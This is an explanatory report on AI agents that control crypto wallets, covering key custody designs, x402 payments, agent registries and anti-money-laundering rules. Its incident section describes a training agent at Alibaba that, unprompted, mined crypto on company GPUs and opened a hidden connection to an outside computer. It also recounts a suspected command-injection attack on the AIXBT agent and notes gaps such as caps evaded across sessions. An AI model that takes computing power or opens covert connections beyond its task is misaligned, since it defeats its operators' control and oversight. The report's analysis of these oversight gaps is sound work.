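# AI agents that hold and move crypto: which rules reach them and where oversight fails

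## Wallets, keys and how money-laundering rules reach crypto

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks with tools. Some agents can pay for things, and one way to enable this is to give them access to a crypto wallet, software or hardware that stores the secret numbers needed to send crypto. Here, an agent wallet is one from which an agent can send funds without a person approving each payment. Such wallets are easy to set up. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists several open-source toolkits for this, including AgentKit, from the exchange company Coinbase. It also describes x402, an open standard that websites can use to charge agents in stablecoins (crypto tokens pegged to a currency, usually the dollar).

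Legislators wrote the rules against money laundering with people and firms in mind, and put most of the duties on intermediaries such as banks and exchanges. An agent wallet can send money without an intermediary, but the law can still reach that money. The payments leave a public record, a company can often freeze the tokens, and somebody usually had to buy them.

### Keys, addresses and signed transfers

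A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies. On open networks such as Bitcoin and Ethereum, anyone can read the ledger and submit transactions to it.

A user takes part using a pair of keys. The private key, k, is a whole number chosen at random from roughly 10^77 possibilities. From it the wallet computes a public key, K = k × G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve that all users share. This computation is almost instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover k from K. The wallet then usually produces an address by running K through a hash function, a one-way scrambling of data into a short string. The address works much like an account number, but no bank or registry issues it, and a person or a program can make as many addresses as they like without giving a name.

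Wallet security depends on nobody being able to work out a private key from its public key. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, warns that a powerful enough quantum computer could do this. On 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect wallet signatures.

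To send money, the wallet writes a message with the recipient's address and the amount, then uses the private key to make a digital signature for it. Only a holder of the private key can produce this signature, but anyone can check it against the public key. The network's computers check the signature and confirm that the funds exist, and one of them adds the transfer to the next block of the ledger. The network cannot distinguish between a person, a company's server and an AI agent that hold the same key. A thief who copies the key can therefore take all the money, and an owner who loses the only copy can no longer move it.

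Transfers are also hard to undo. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) explain in *Blockchain Technology Overview* that recipients usually wait to treat a transfer as final until the network has added several blocks after the one containing it, because a competing version of the ledger can displace the newest blocks. Reversing the transfer after that would require either control of most of the network's resources or an agreement among its users to change the software. In 2016, Ethereum's users agreed to a change that returned about $50 million an attacker had taken from the DAO, a program on the network.

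Ordinary mistakes get no such rescue. Marino and Juels describe an agent named Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip someone $100 in the token SOL but sent tokens worth $450,000. A bank might have recalled a payment like that, but only the recipient could return these tokens.

Anyone can see every transfer on the ledger, with its amount and both addresses, but the ledger does not show names. A bank, by contrast, knows the names and keeps the payments private. An investigator can follow crypto from address to address unless the owner has used a mixer (a service or program that breaks the visible link between sender and recipient). To connect an address with a person, the investigator needs some fact from outside the ledger.

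### Who holds the key

Many crypto users never see a private key because they have an account with a custodian, a firm that holds the keys and so controls the assets for them. The customer logs in and asks for a transfer, and the firm signs it. This arrangement is called a custodial wallet. For the police, it is similar to a bank account because the firm can refuse a payment, lock the account and hand over the customer's details. When one customer pays another at the same firm, the firm usually records the payment only in its own books, not on the blockchain.

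With a self-custodied wallet, which officials call "unhosted" or "self-hosted", the user controls the key and no firm stands between the user and the network. The company that wrote the wallet software normally cannot move the funds, and it generally does not have the duties of a financial firm as long as it does not also exchange or transfer crypto for its users. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards against money laundering, takes this position in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026).

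### What stablecoins and smart contracts add

For an agent that buys services priced in dollars, it is risky to hold a currency that may lose a tenth of its value in a week. Stablecoins remove most of that risk. Typically, a customer pays dollars to an issuer, which creates the same number of tokens and later buys tokens back at the same price. According to FATF, stablecoins in circulation were worth $316 billion in October 2025. Ordinary currency, nearly all of it dollars, backed 95% of that value.

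Issuers check the identity of customers who buy tokens directly from them, but they may not know who holds the tokens after those customers transfer them.

The issuer still has some control over the tokens because a stablecoin runs on a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that can hold assets and move them by fixed rules. The issuer can include in those rules a list of addresses that may not send or receive the token. The owner of a listed address cannot move the tokens there, even if the wallet is self-custodied and the issuer doesn't know who the owner is. The issuers of the two best-known dollar tokens, USDT and USDC, can both freeze tokens this way. A few stablecoins, such as DAI, have no freeze function.

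Issuers can freeze most of the stablecoins, or digital dollars, that an agent would spend, so the recurring claim that nobody can stop the money is wrong for those coins. It is right for bitcoin and for ether, Ethereum's own currency. Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts generally cannot be frozen. They acknowledge the exception for stablecoins but doubt that it counts for much, since launderers go on using them. The analytics firm Chainalysis, which FATF cites, estimated that stablecoins made up 84% of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions in 2025, compared with about 30% of all transaction volume on blockchains. Criminals like a steady price and a deep market, as other users do. Their preference for stablecoins suggests that the risk of a freeze does not deter them much, but it is little evidence of how well a freeze works once an issuer imposes one.

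Smart contracts can also take the place of a business. On a decentralised exchange, a user does not open an account. The user's wallet sends one token to a contract, which sends back another at a price set by a formula. Trading, lending and similar services that work this way are called decentralised finance, or DeFi. In many cases, nobody can change the contract once it is on the blockchain.

### How anti-money-laundering law works

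Money laundering means disguising the criminal origin of money, and it is a crime no matter who does it or what technology they use. A large body of preventive rules also binds the firms that money passes through. *From cash to crypto*, a Bank for International Settlements paper by Minto, Kosse and colleagues (2026), explains why the law makes banks gatekeepers. A criminal who pays another criminal has no motive to report the payment, but a bank between them can see both its customer and the transaction, and a state can license, inspect and fine the bank.

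The gatekeeper has four main jobs:

- It identifies its customer, finds out who really owns the money, and keeps that knowledge up to date. This is customer due diligence, and the familiar know-your-customer check is part of it.
- It monitors payments and keeps records of them.
- It reports suspicious activity to a government office, the financial intelligence unit.
- It refuses to deal with people and organisations on sanctions lists.

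The Travel Rule also requires regulated firms to pass on the sender's and recipient's details with a transfer. Sanctions apply more widely than the other rules because they can also bind individuals who don't act as gatekeepers for others.

States have repeatedly extended money-laundering rules by adding more kinds of business to the list of gatekeepers. The European Union's first directive, in 1991, covered banks and other financial institutions. A 2001 revision added lawyers, accountants, estate agents and casinos, among others, and a 2018 revision added crypto exchanges and firms that hold customers' keys.

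Cash payments have always been hard for money-laundering rules to reach because no business stands between the payer and the recipient. A 2024 EU regulation limits cash payments for goods and services to €10,000. Self-custodied crypto payments have no intermediary either, but Minto and colleagues point out that the EU has set no such limit for them. They expect a "waterbed effect", in which restricting one means of payment pushes illicit money into another. They think self-custodied crypto may attract criminals even more than cash does, because cash is bulky and has to be moved physically.

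This is a hypothesis, and they ask for data to test it. Good data will be hard to get. FATF has tried to measure how much crypto moves directly between users' own wallets, but analytics companies' estimates disagreed so much that it gave no firm figure.

FATF issued its first recommendations in 1990, on drug money, and its standards are now the global benchmark. States, not FATF, pass the laws, license and supervise firms, and prosecute launderers. Under Recommendation 15, which covers crypto, every state should license or register virtual asset service providers (VASPs), supervise them, and penalise those that break the rules. A VASP is, roughly, a person or firm that exchanges, transfers or safeguards crypto for others as a business.

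States have been slow to carry this out. According to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Updates Standards on Virtual Assets and VASPs* (2026), a summary of FATF's July review, 83% of the jurisdictions surveyed had Travel Rule legislation, up from 73% a year earlier, but many authorities were not yet supervising or enforcing effectively. A payment can therefore go from a closely supervised exchange in one country to an exchange in another country that nobody inspects.

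### A worked example: an agent with $10,000

Suppose a person (the principal) wants an AI agent to run a small online project on their behalf. The principal buys $10,000 of a dollar stablecoin at an exchange, moves it to a self-custodied wallet, and gives the agent use of the key. The agent then makes four payments. This example excludes network fees.

| Step | What happens | Is a regulated firm present? |
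|---|---|---|
| Funding | The principal buys $10,000 of stablecoin and withdraws it to the wallet | Yes. The exchange has identified the principal and sees the wallet's address |
| Computing | The agent pays $2,000 to a company that rents out computers | Perhaps. A payment firm may handle the sale, or the seller may take the tokens straight into its own wallet |
| Swap | The agent trades $3,000 of stablecoin for ether on a decentralised exchange | Usually none that checks the user. The answer turns on whether somebody controls the exchange |
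| Agent to agent | The agent pays $1,000 to another agent's self-custodied wallet | No |
| Cashing out | The agent sends the last $4,000 of stablecoin to an account at an exchange | Yes. The exchange has identified the account's owner, who may or may not be the principal |

The firms that certainly have duties are those that turn ordinary money into crypto (the on-ramp) and crypto back into money (the off-ramp). FATF says a VASP should collect the details of sender and recipient even when the other side of the transfer is a self-custodied wallet. Between the two ramps, a payment from one agent to another involves no firm that could ask questions or file a report. As the money passes through more agents, the exchanges at either end see less of the chain.

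The stablecoin's issuer is a partial exception. It can track every transfer of its token on the ledger and freeze what remains in the wallet, but it has no control over the $3,000 that became ether.

The off-ramp may also matter less in future. If enough sellers accept stablecoins directly, an agent could earn and spend for years without cashing out. FATF has asked states to watch for this. It reports assessments that North Korean entities have used USDT in sales of military equipment and raw materials, but says there is still little data on such purchases in general.

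Whether the agent's money could escape human accountability depends on whether anyone can trace the money and stop it, and on whether anyone can hold a person responsible for what the agent did with it. The two answers can differ, because an issuer can freeze a wallet without ever identifying its owner, and a court can convict a principal after the money is gone.

Marino and Juels fear a case in which the answer to both questions is no. In that case, an agent operates under a pseudonym on computers that no single party controls, and the people it defrauds have nobody to sue and no funds to recover. The agent in the example is very different, because an exchange has had its principal's name on file since the day the agent was funded. There may be no such record for the second agent, which received $1,000 from a piece of software.

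## How an AI agent comes to control a wallet, and who can still stop it

Whether anyone can stop that second agent from spending its $1,000 depends on how it came to use a key. Some developers paste the private key into the agent's server. Others let the agent ask a company for signatures, up to a limit. A developer can also run the agent inside sealed hardware that creates the key, so no person ever has a copy.

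The operator, the person or firm that runs the agent's software and pays for its computers, is often also the principal. The operator can always try to switch the software off, but the money stays where it is, and a copy of the agent on another machine with the same key can keep spending it. A stablecoin's issuer can freeze its tokens however the agent holds the key, so the ways of holding the key differ mainly in who else can intervene.

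*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains why developers are likely to give AI agents control of crypto before they give them control of bank accounts. A bank would put an agent through account opening and identity checks, and would want to settle who is liable for it. DeFi services usually require none of this.

### A private key on the agent's server

In the simplest arrangement, a developer gives an AI agent control of a wallet with a few lines of code. Coinbase's *Wallet Management*, a guide to its AgentKit toolkit, recommends a wallet that Coinbase hosts. It also shows developers how to load a private key for the Solana blockchain from an environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on. By default, an agent built with AgentKit can look up its wallet's address, check the balance and transfer assets.

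Anyone who can read that setting can sign, including the operator, a hacker who gets into the server, and the agent if it can run commands there. The operator can write a spending limit into the agent's software, but the blockchain does not enforce it.

Nobody can cancel a private key. An operator who suspects a leak has to move the money to a new address before a thief empties the old one. If the operator disappears, the agent can keep spending for as long as the server runs. If the server then shuts down and nobody has a backup of the key, the remaining money is lost.

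### A wallet firm that signs for the agent

Most products for agents keep the key that controls the money away from the AI model. In the usual design, as the wallet company MetaMask describes it, the agent has a separate key that only proves who is asking for a signature. The key to the money stays inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a walled-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's administrator cannot read.

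Coinbase's server wallets use a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Amazon's hardware. A request arrives with the developer's "Wallet Secret". The TEE checks it, decrypts the private key, signs the transaction and returns the result. Outside the TEE, Coinbase stores the key only in encrypted form.

Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets, ready-made wallets for AI agents, on 11 February 2026. Reppel and Nickerson (2026) say in *Introducing Agentic Wallets* that customers can limit what an agent spends per session and per transaction, and that the system automatically blocks payments it rates as high-risk. According to the documentation for Base, the blockchain Coinbase started, users sign in with a one-time code sent by email. So anyone who can read the email account, possibly including an agent with access to its principal's inbox, has a way into the wallet.

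Coinbase keeps the sealed key whole, whereas Circle, which issues USDC, splits the key to each of its Agent Wallets into two shares that are both needed to sign. In a simple version, the private key is the sum of two random numbers, k = k₁ + k₂ (the sum wraps round at a fixed size, like hours on a clock). The public key is then K = k₁ × G + k₂ × G, so each holder can calculate one half without revealing their share. They can also sign by exchanging messages, without ever putting the complete key on one machine. Circle says that it cannot move funds without the customer's authorisation, that the agent never sees the shares, and that it screens every transfer against sanctions controls before sending it to the blockchain.

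A wallet firm of either type can therefore stop an agent by declining to sign. Coinbase's *Server Wallets* states that private keys are never accessible, "even to Coinbase", but the company runs the system that decides which requests go through. It also lets a developer who has lost the Wallet Secret create a new one on its website, so control of the wallet depends partly on the developer's Coinbase account.

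Coinbase's guides describe custody inconsistently. Reppel and Nickerson call the agent's wallet "non-custodial", while another Coinbase guide recommends Server Wallets to users who want "backend-controlled or custodial wallets". Neither label determines whether such a firm legally counts as a regulated business.

If the operator disappears, a court can still send an order to the firm. The agent can keep spending up to its caps until its access lapses or the firm acts. Key export leaves a large gap in this protection. Coinbase lets customers export keys from Server Wallets, and according to a report carried by Binance, users of Agentic Wallets can do so too, although agents cannot. A customer who exports the key and gives it to the agent is back to the first arrangement, with no caps.

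Hiding the key from the model keeps the model from leaking it, but an attacker who talks the agent into requesting a payment still gets a valid signature. Spending caps limit the damage, but a per-session cap doesn't limit the number of sessions. An agent capped at $50 per session can lose $500 a day if it opens ten sessions a day.

### Smart accounts with limited keys

The limits described so far are settings on a company's computers. A developer can put them on the blockchain instead by using a smart account, a smart contract that holds the money and takes instructions from several keys with different powers.

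The owner's key can do anything, including replace the other keys. The agent gets a session key that works only under set conditions. For example, it might allow the agent to send up to 50 USDC a day to two named addresses until the end of June. When the agent signs a payment, the contract checks the signature and the conditions, and rejects the payment if either check fails. The owner can revoke the session key in one transaction. Alchemy, which sells such tools, reports that its competitors Crossmint and Cobo also use an owner key and a more limited agent key.

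A smart account keeps working if the company that wrote it goes out of business, and anyone can read its rules on the ledger. But an error in the contract can expose the whole balance, and the owner has to notice a problem before revoking anything.

If the operator disappears, the agent can keep moving money until its session key expires. If the key expires on 30 June, the money then stays in the wallet until someone with the owner's key moves it. If the key has no expiry date and a limit of 50 USDC a day, the agent could take out 10,000 USDC over 200 days with nobody watching.

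### A person who must also sign

A multi-signature wallet releases money only when enough keyholders have signed. In a two-of-three wallet, for example, the agent might have one key, its principal another, and a colleague the third as a backup. The agent proposes a payment, and nothing moves until one of the two people signs as well.

A wallet that needs a person to approve every payment is not really an agent wallet in the sense used here. Human approval still matters because developers can combine it with the other arrangements, so that the agent signs alone for small sums and needs a person's approval for large ones. Alchemy's comparison lists human approval among the rules that customers of the wallet firm Privy can set.

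A multi-signature wallet blocks a payment until a person approves it, while a wallet with caps lets payments within the caps go through unless someone intervenes. Requiring approval gives more protection but takes time. At ten seconds each, approving 1,000 one-cent payments, worth $10 in total, would take nearly three hours. People also approve payments without reading them when they get tired.

If the human signer for a two-of-two wallet disappears, the money is stuck. In the two-of-three wallet, the colleague can still sign with the agent. But if someone stores the backup key on the agent's server, the agent has two keys and can move the money without anyone else's signature.

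### A key that no person has

Sealed hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), can also keep the private key from the operator. The TEE runs the agent's software and generates the key internally, and only that software can sign with it.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that secure hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE) can keep a program's data secret and certify that a particular program produced a particular result. A developer could use this to show investors that the agent trades by its published rules and that the developer cannot steal their money. Marino and Juels describe a partnership between ElizaOS, a widely used open-source framework for building agents, and Oasis, a blockchain network, that lets developers run agents on a decentralised network of TEEs.

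TEEs do not guarantee that the program keeps running, because whoever owns the machine can unplug it. The developer may also have kept the right to update the software, and if the agent calls an AI model over the internet, the model's provider can cut it off. Such an agent is hard to stop only if its designers have dealt with all three possibilities, for instance by copying the encrypted key to many machines with different owners and running the model on them too.

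Such an agent can keep spending after its operator disappears, as long as somebody hosts it. If the last machine with the key goes offline, the money is lost. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto, but say researchers have yet to work out which of these threats are realistic.

### Money in a contract that the agent deployed

An agent can also write a smart contract, put it on the blockchain and send money to it. From then on, nobody signs for that money. The contract pays out whenever someone sends it a transaction that meets its conditions.

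Marino and Juels imagine an agent that launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Switching off the agent would not end the scheme, and usually nobody can change the contract's code, so victims could still send it money and earlier investors could still withdraw it.

Some contracts include a function that lets a chosen address pause the contract, replace its code or withdraw its funds. When an agent writes the contract, whether it includes such a function depends on what the agent's operator asked for and checked. Even without one, a stablecoin's issuer can freeze its tokens at the contract's address, as it can at any other address.

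| Arrangement | Who can sign | Who can stop the spending | If the operator disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key on the server | Anyone with a copy of the key | Nobody can cancel the key, but anyone who has it can move the money first | The agent can spend until the server shuts down |
| Wallet firm's interface | The firm's system, at the agent's request; with split keys, both holders together | The operator or the firm | The agent can spend up to its caps until its access lapses or the firm acts |
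| Smart account with session key | The agent within its limits, the owner without limits | Whoever has the owner's key | The agent can spend until the session key expires |
| Multi-signature wallet | The agent and a person together | The person, by not signing | Nothing moves unless enough other signers remain |
| Agent and key in sealed hardware | Only the program in the hardware | Whoever runs the machines, or the developer if the software accepts updates | The agent can spend for as long as somebody hosts it |
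| Contract that the agent deployed | Nobody; the contract pays when its conditions are met | Only someone to whom the code gives that power | The contract works as before |

### One x402 payment, step by step

An agent that can sign transactions also needs somewhere to spend, and card networks are poorly suited to very small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the payment company Stripe's standard US rate for online card payments as 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a one-cent purchase would be about 30 times the price.

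Coinbase released x402 in May 2025 to make such purchases practical. The name comes from a web status code, 402 "Payment Required", that went largely unused for decades. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) and Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, both describe how it works. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent:

1. The agent's software requests the forecast from a website, as a browser would.
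2. The website's server replies with code 402, a price of 0.01 USDC on the Base blockchain, and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount to go to that address. It has not yet sent anything to the blockchain.
4. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached. A company called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee.
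5. The USDC contract checks the signature, moves the cent and marks the authorisation as used. The server sends the forecast.

The facilitator never holds the agent's money and cannot redirect it. It can refuse to submit the payment, but the agent or the seller could find another facilitator. One facilitator handled 63.54% of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base, so its refusal would still inconvenience many users. The ledger lists the facilitator's address as the sender of the transaction, so an investigator has to read the authorisation to find the wallet that paid.

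x402 does not fully tie payment to delivery. *Five Attacks* shows that a badly built server may deliver its goods several times for one signed payment, and that an agent can pay and receive nothing. The network fee works out at about a quarter of a cent per payment, based on Ling and colleagues' totals. That is more than the price when a service charges a tenth of a cent, and the facilitator absorbs the difference.

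### What the ERC-8004 registries record

An agent that receives a price and an address through x402 has no particular reason to trust the seller. ERC-8004, a standard launched on Ethereum in January 2026, is meant to provide one through three public registries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first study of how people use these registries.

The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that its owner can sell or give away. The entry links to a file describing what the agent does and where to reach it. The entry also gives a payment address, which starts out as the owner's. To change that address, the owner needs a signature from the new wallet. The registry does not require the name of a person or company, so an investigator looking up an agent will find its owner's blockchain address and whatever the owner chose to write in the file.

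Customers can leave scores in the Reputation Registry, with short tags for what each score measures, such as uptime. They can choose to attach proof that they paid the agent. The registry rejects scores from the agent's own controllers, but they can easily get round this by using a second address. The Validation Registry would record independent checks of the agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it as of 13 May 2026, when their data ended.

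By then, users had registered about 173,000 agents on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, but most of the entries were placeholders. Roughly 12,000 agents had a valid description file and at least one service to contact. They made up 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base.

The review scores had worse problems. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as addresses acting together in groups. After they removed those reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback left. Posting a fake review cost a few cents on Ethereum and less than a cent on the other two networks. The registries currently do little to help anyone find out which person is behind an agent, and not much more to help an agent choose a supplier.

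### Lobstar Wilde, AIXBT and the Alibaba agent

Three incidents come up again and again in writing about agents and crypto, often in garbled form.

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built Lobstar Wilde, the agent behind the mistaken tip mentioned earlier. On 20 February 2026 Pash gave it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL and told it to become a millionaire. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and sent the agent 5% of the supply. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, which draws on Pash's own technical account, a user asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent meant to send about $300 worth of LOBSTAR but sent all of its roughly 53 million tokens. So the token was LOBSTAR, not SOL as in Marino and Juels's summary.

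The cost of the mistake is less clear. On paper, the tokens were worth about $441,000 according to SolanaFloor and about $250,000 according to ForkLog. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got only around $40,000, probably because few buyers would pay the quoted price for so many tokens at once.

Pash traced the mistake to a crash. When he restarted the agent, it had kept its notes and personality files but lost the conversation in which it learned of its large balance. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR to give away, checked the wallet, saw about 52 million tokens, mistook them for the new purchase and sent them all. Nobody attacked it, and nothing in Pash's account suggests that it was trying to give away its large balance. A limit on transaction size would probably have stopped the transfer, if it covered such an obscure token and priced it sensibly.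 Coinbase had launched a wallet with such limits nine days earlier.

AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on crypto markets, lost about 55 ether, then worth around $100,000, in March 2025. Marino and Juels call this a command injection attack, which suggests that somebody tricked the software with a crafted message. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported on the same day that the maintainer, known as 0rxbt, denied that anyone had manipulated the agent and blamed a "dashboard access hack". The Block also wrote that AIXBT sent the money after two "malicious replies", and suspected that someone had injected commands, but had no technical breakdown of the attack.

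These accounts are compatible, since someone who had broken into the dashboard could have used it to feed the agent those replies. The maintainer had a reason to play down any weakness in the model, because traders were selling AIXBT's token that day, but the only first-hand account places the break-in at the dashboard, an ordinary web login that people used to run the agent. The team still controlled the rest of the system and was able to pause the dashboard, change servers and move to new keys, but these steps could not recover the ether.

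*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the researchers involved, describes the third incident, which happened while they were training an agent at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers, some of it typical of crypto mining (running computers to earn newly issued coins). The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or a break-in, but the alerts kept recurring, and their times matched episodes in the team's logs when the agent was running code. The agent had used the company's graphics processors for mining and, in another instance, had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, though it had not been prompted to do either.

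This is the most worrying of the three cases because the agent did something nobody wanted without an attacker or an obvious mistake. Marino and Juels write that it opened the tunnels in order to mine, but the researchers report the tunnel and the mining as separate findings and mention no wallet or coins earned. The case is evidence that training can produce an agent that takes computing power for mining, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have collected or spent the proceeds. A firewall on computers that its developers controlled caught the agent. An agent on rented machines might not be behind such a firewall.

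### How much agents do with money

Industry accounts describe heavy use of x402. Reppel and Nickerson wrote in February 2026 that it had carried over 50 million transactions, and they looked forward to "truly self-sustaining machine economies" in which agents buy their own computing and storage. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) puts the count at about 130 million by May and notes that Google, Cloudflare, Stripe and Amazon's cloud division had built x402 into their products.

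Ling and colleagues tried to measure how much of this was real trade. They collected all 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base in the 280 days up to 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or had addresses in a matching pattern, then checked whether each payment left the payer's group. They could not rely on the usual signs of fake trading, such as identical amounts at regular intervals, because genuine agents also pay the same tiny price repeatedly.

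| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or round a closed group of wallets | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| To another wallet in the payer's linked group | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Outside any group that the researchers could identify | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Most of the payments in the top row came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times and all stopped within two seconds on 28 November 2025. If Coinbase's figure of 50 million included these payments, they made up about half of it. Another 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that had funded the group. Faking activity like this costs almost nothing because the facilitator pays the network fees.

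Of the $12.8 million that left the payers' groups, only $187,861, or about $670 a day, went to a seller listed in Coinbase's catalogue of x402 services. This is a minimum for independent trade, since some unlisted sellers are surely genuine and a linked group may be a wallet company moving money for real customers. Ling and colleagues therefore put independent trade between $187,861 and $20.3 million. Even the lower figure may include payments not made by agents, because the ledger doesn't show whether an AI model or a simple script made a payment. Ling and colleagues also counted $9 million in payments on Solana, using a rougher method.

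Trading is harder to measure. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) started with more than 1,900 crypto projects that market databases tag as AI. They found 1,035 that presented themselves as AI tools for investing through DeFi, and examined ten of them closely. Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled money. Two put money into lending and similar services, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades.

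Yu and colleagues picked the ten projects by hand, favouring large ones and a mix of strategies, and they say the sample is not representative, so their result does not show that 30% of the 1,900 projects trade. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto, and the third works at the blockchain company Ava Labs, so their scepticism at least runs against their employers' interests. The researchers also interviewed core contributors to ElizaOS and Virtuals, the two leading platforms for such agents. The Virtuals team, whose platform had launched over 17,000 agents by September 2025, said most were basic connections to other services and that there were "not a ton that are advanced execution level". The ElizaOS team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Those judgements concern 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

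These agents also managed far less money than their tokens were worth. The token of ai16z, the best-known trading agent, was worth $2.7 billion at its peak in January 2025, but the agent's own funds never exceeded $23 million and had fallen to about $139,000 by the end of November. Giza, a service that places customers' money in DeFi, had 30,000 agents managing a total of $6.9 million, or about $230 each. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) screened 979 tokens linked to AI agents and found that the typical one was dormant, while the ten largest accounted for 57.8% of the total value.

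Allen and colleagues, who are mostly crypto researchers, think the industry still has to show by measurement that crypto serves agents better than ordinary payment systems do. Some of what needs measuring may not be visible. Yu and colleagues studied ten projects, four of which published their wallet addresses, so anyone could see every transfer those four made. They still could not tell whether an agent had decided on those transfers or a person had signed them by hand.

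## When holding or moving crypto makes someone a regulated business

To decide who needs a licence, regulators ask whose crypto it was, who could move it, and whether someone was moving it as a service to others. It makes little difference whether an agent decided on the transfer or a person signed it by hand. A firm that keeps or sends crypto for customers generally needs a licence, while people who spend their own generally don't, whatever software they use.

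A firm that holds or moves crypto can fall under money-laundering law, custody rules, or both. Money-laundering law determines which businesses must register and check their customers, while custody rules determine how a business must look after someone else's property.

### FATF's definition of a VASP

Most countries start from FATF's definition, which FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) quotes in full. A VASP carries out at least one of five activities:

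1. exchanging crypto for ordinary money
2. exchanging one kind of crypto for another
3. transferring crypto
4. safeguarding or administering crypto, or "instruments enabling control" over it, such as private keys
5. taking part in, and providing financial services for, an issuer's offer or sale of crypto

The list applies only to a natural or legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property and be taken to court. That person must also carry out the activity as a business, for or on behalf of another natural or legal person.

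An AI agent could carry out all five activities, but it cannot itself be a VASP because it is neither a human being nor an organisation. Similarly, FATF applies its standards only to a person who has control or sufficient influence over a DeFi service, not to the software behind it.

FATF reads "conducts" in the definition broadly enough to include actively helping to provide a service, so someone who runs a website through which customers reach a DeFi exchange may be a VASP without handling customers' money. But FATF's 2021 guidance reads "as a business" to exclude people who do these things very rarely and for non-commercial reasons.

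Some lawyers think this already reaches too far. Patti, in *Towards a Global Anti-Money Laundering Law for Crypto-Assets*, argues that regulators should concentrate on VASPs, the main on-ramps and off-ramps, and not extend oversight to DeFi participants. Patti expects enforcement in fully decentralised systems to be costly and to hold back innovation. That trade-off is reasonable as long as criminals need to cash out, but it looks worse if agents seldom have to.

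### Users, exchangers and administrators in US law

The main US category is the money transmitter. Federal regulations define money transmission as accepting currency, funds or "other value that substitutes for currency" from one person and sending it to another person or place by any means. FinCEN (2013), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, applied this definition to virtual currency by sorting people into three roles:

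- A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services.
- An exchanger is in the business of exchanging virtual currency for ordinary money, other funds or other virtual currency.
- An administrator is in the business of issuing a virtual currency and has the authority to redeem it.

Exchangers and administrators of virtual currency are money transmitters if they accept and transmit it or buy and sell it, unless an exemption applies. Users are not money transmitters. A money transmitter must register with FinCEN, run an anti-money-laundering programme, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Nearly every state also licenses money transmitters, although states differ on whether their laws cover crypto. Running an unregistered money transmitting business can be a federal crime.

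The US rules lack FATF's "as a business" limit. They cover people who transmit money "whether or not on a regular basis", except individuals who do it infrequently and without seeking a profit. One paid transfer for a stranger could therefore bring someone under the rules.

FinCEN defines a user as someone who obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services, which leaves out many people who hold crypto for other reasons. It filled this gap with two rulings in January 2014. FinCEN ruled that a company investing in virtual currency solely for its own account is not a money transmitter, and neither is a miner who spends or sells newly issued coins for the miner's own purposes. It explained that a person's status depends on what they use the currency for and for whose benefit. It added that payments to third parties on the instructions of a seller or creditor need close scrutiny, because they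 may amount to money transmission.

Stablecoin issuers fit the old definition of an administrator, but the GENIUS Act of July 2025 created a separate federal regime for them. A joint proposal of 8 April 2026 by FinCEN and the Treasury's sanctions office would set out the anti-money-laundering and sanctions duties of "permitted payment stablecoin issuers" (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

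### FinCEN's four questions about wallets

In 2019 FinCEN published longer guidance on particular business models. According to RegTrax's *Application of FinCEN’s Regulations to Certain Business Models Involving Convertible Virtual Currencies*, an entry in a Stanford database, the guidance applies existing rules and creates no new requirements. For a firm that stands between an owner and the owner's crypto, FinCEN considers four things:

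- who owns the value
- where the value is stored
- whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, here the blockchain
- whether the firm has total independent control over the value

A custodial wallet firm is a money transmitter. The customer owns the crypto but deals with the firm instead of the blockchain, and the firm can move the crypto by itself. The firm is still a money transmitter if a contract forbids it to act without the customer's instructions, because FinCEN looks at what the firm is able to do.

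An owner who buys things for personal use from a self-custodied wallet is just a user, since no intermediary is present.

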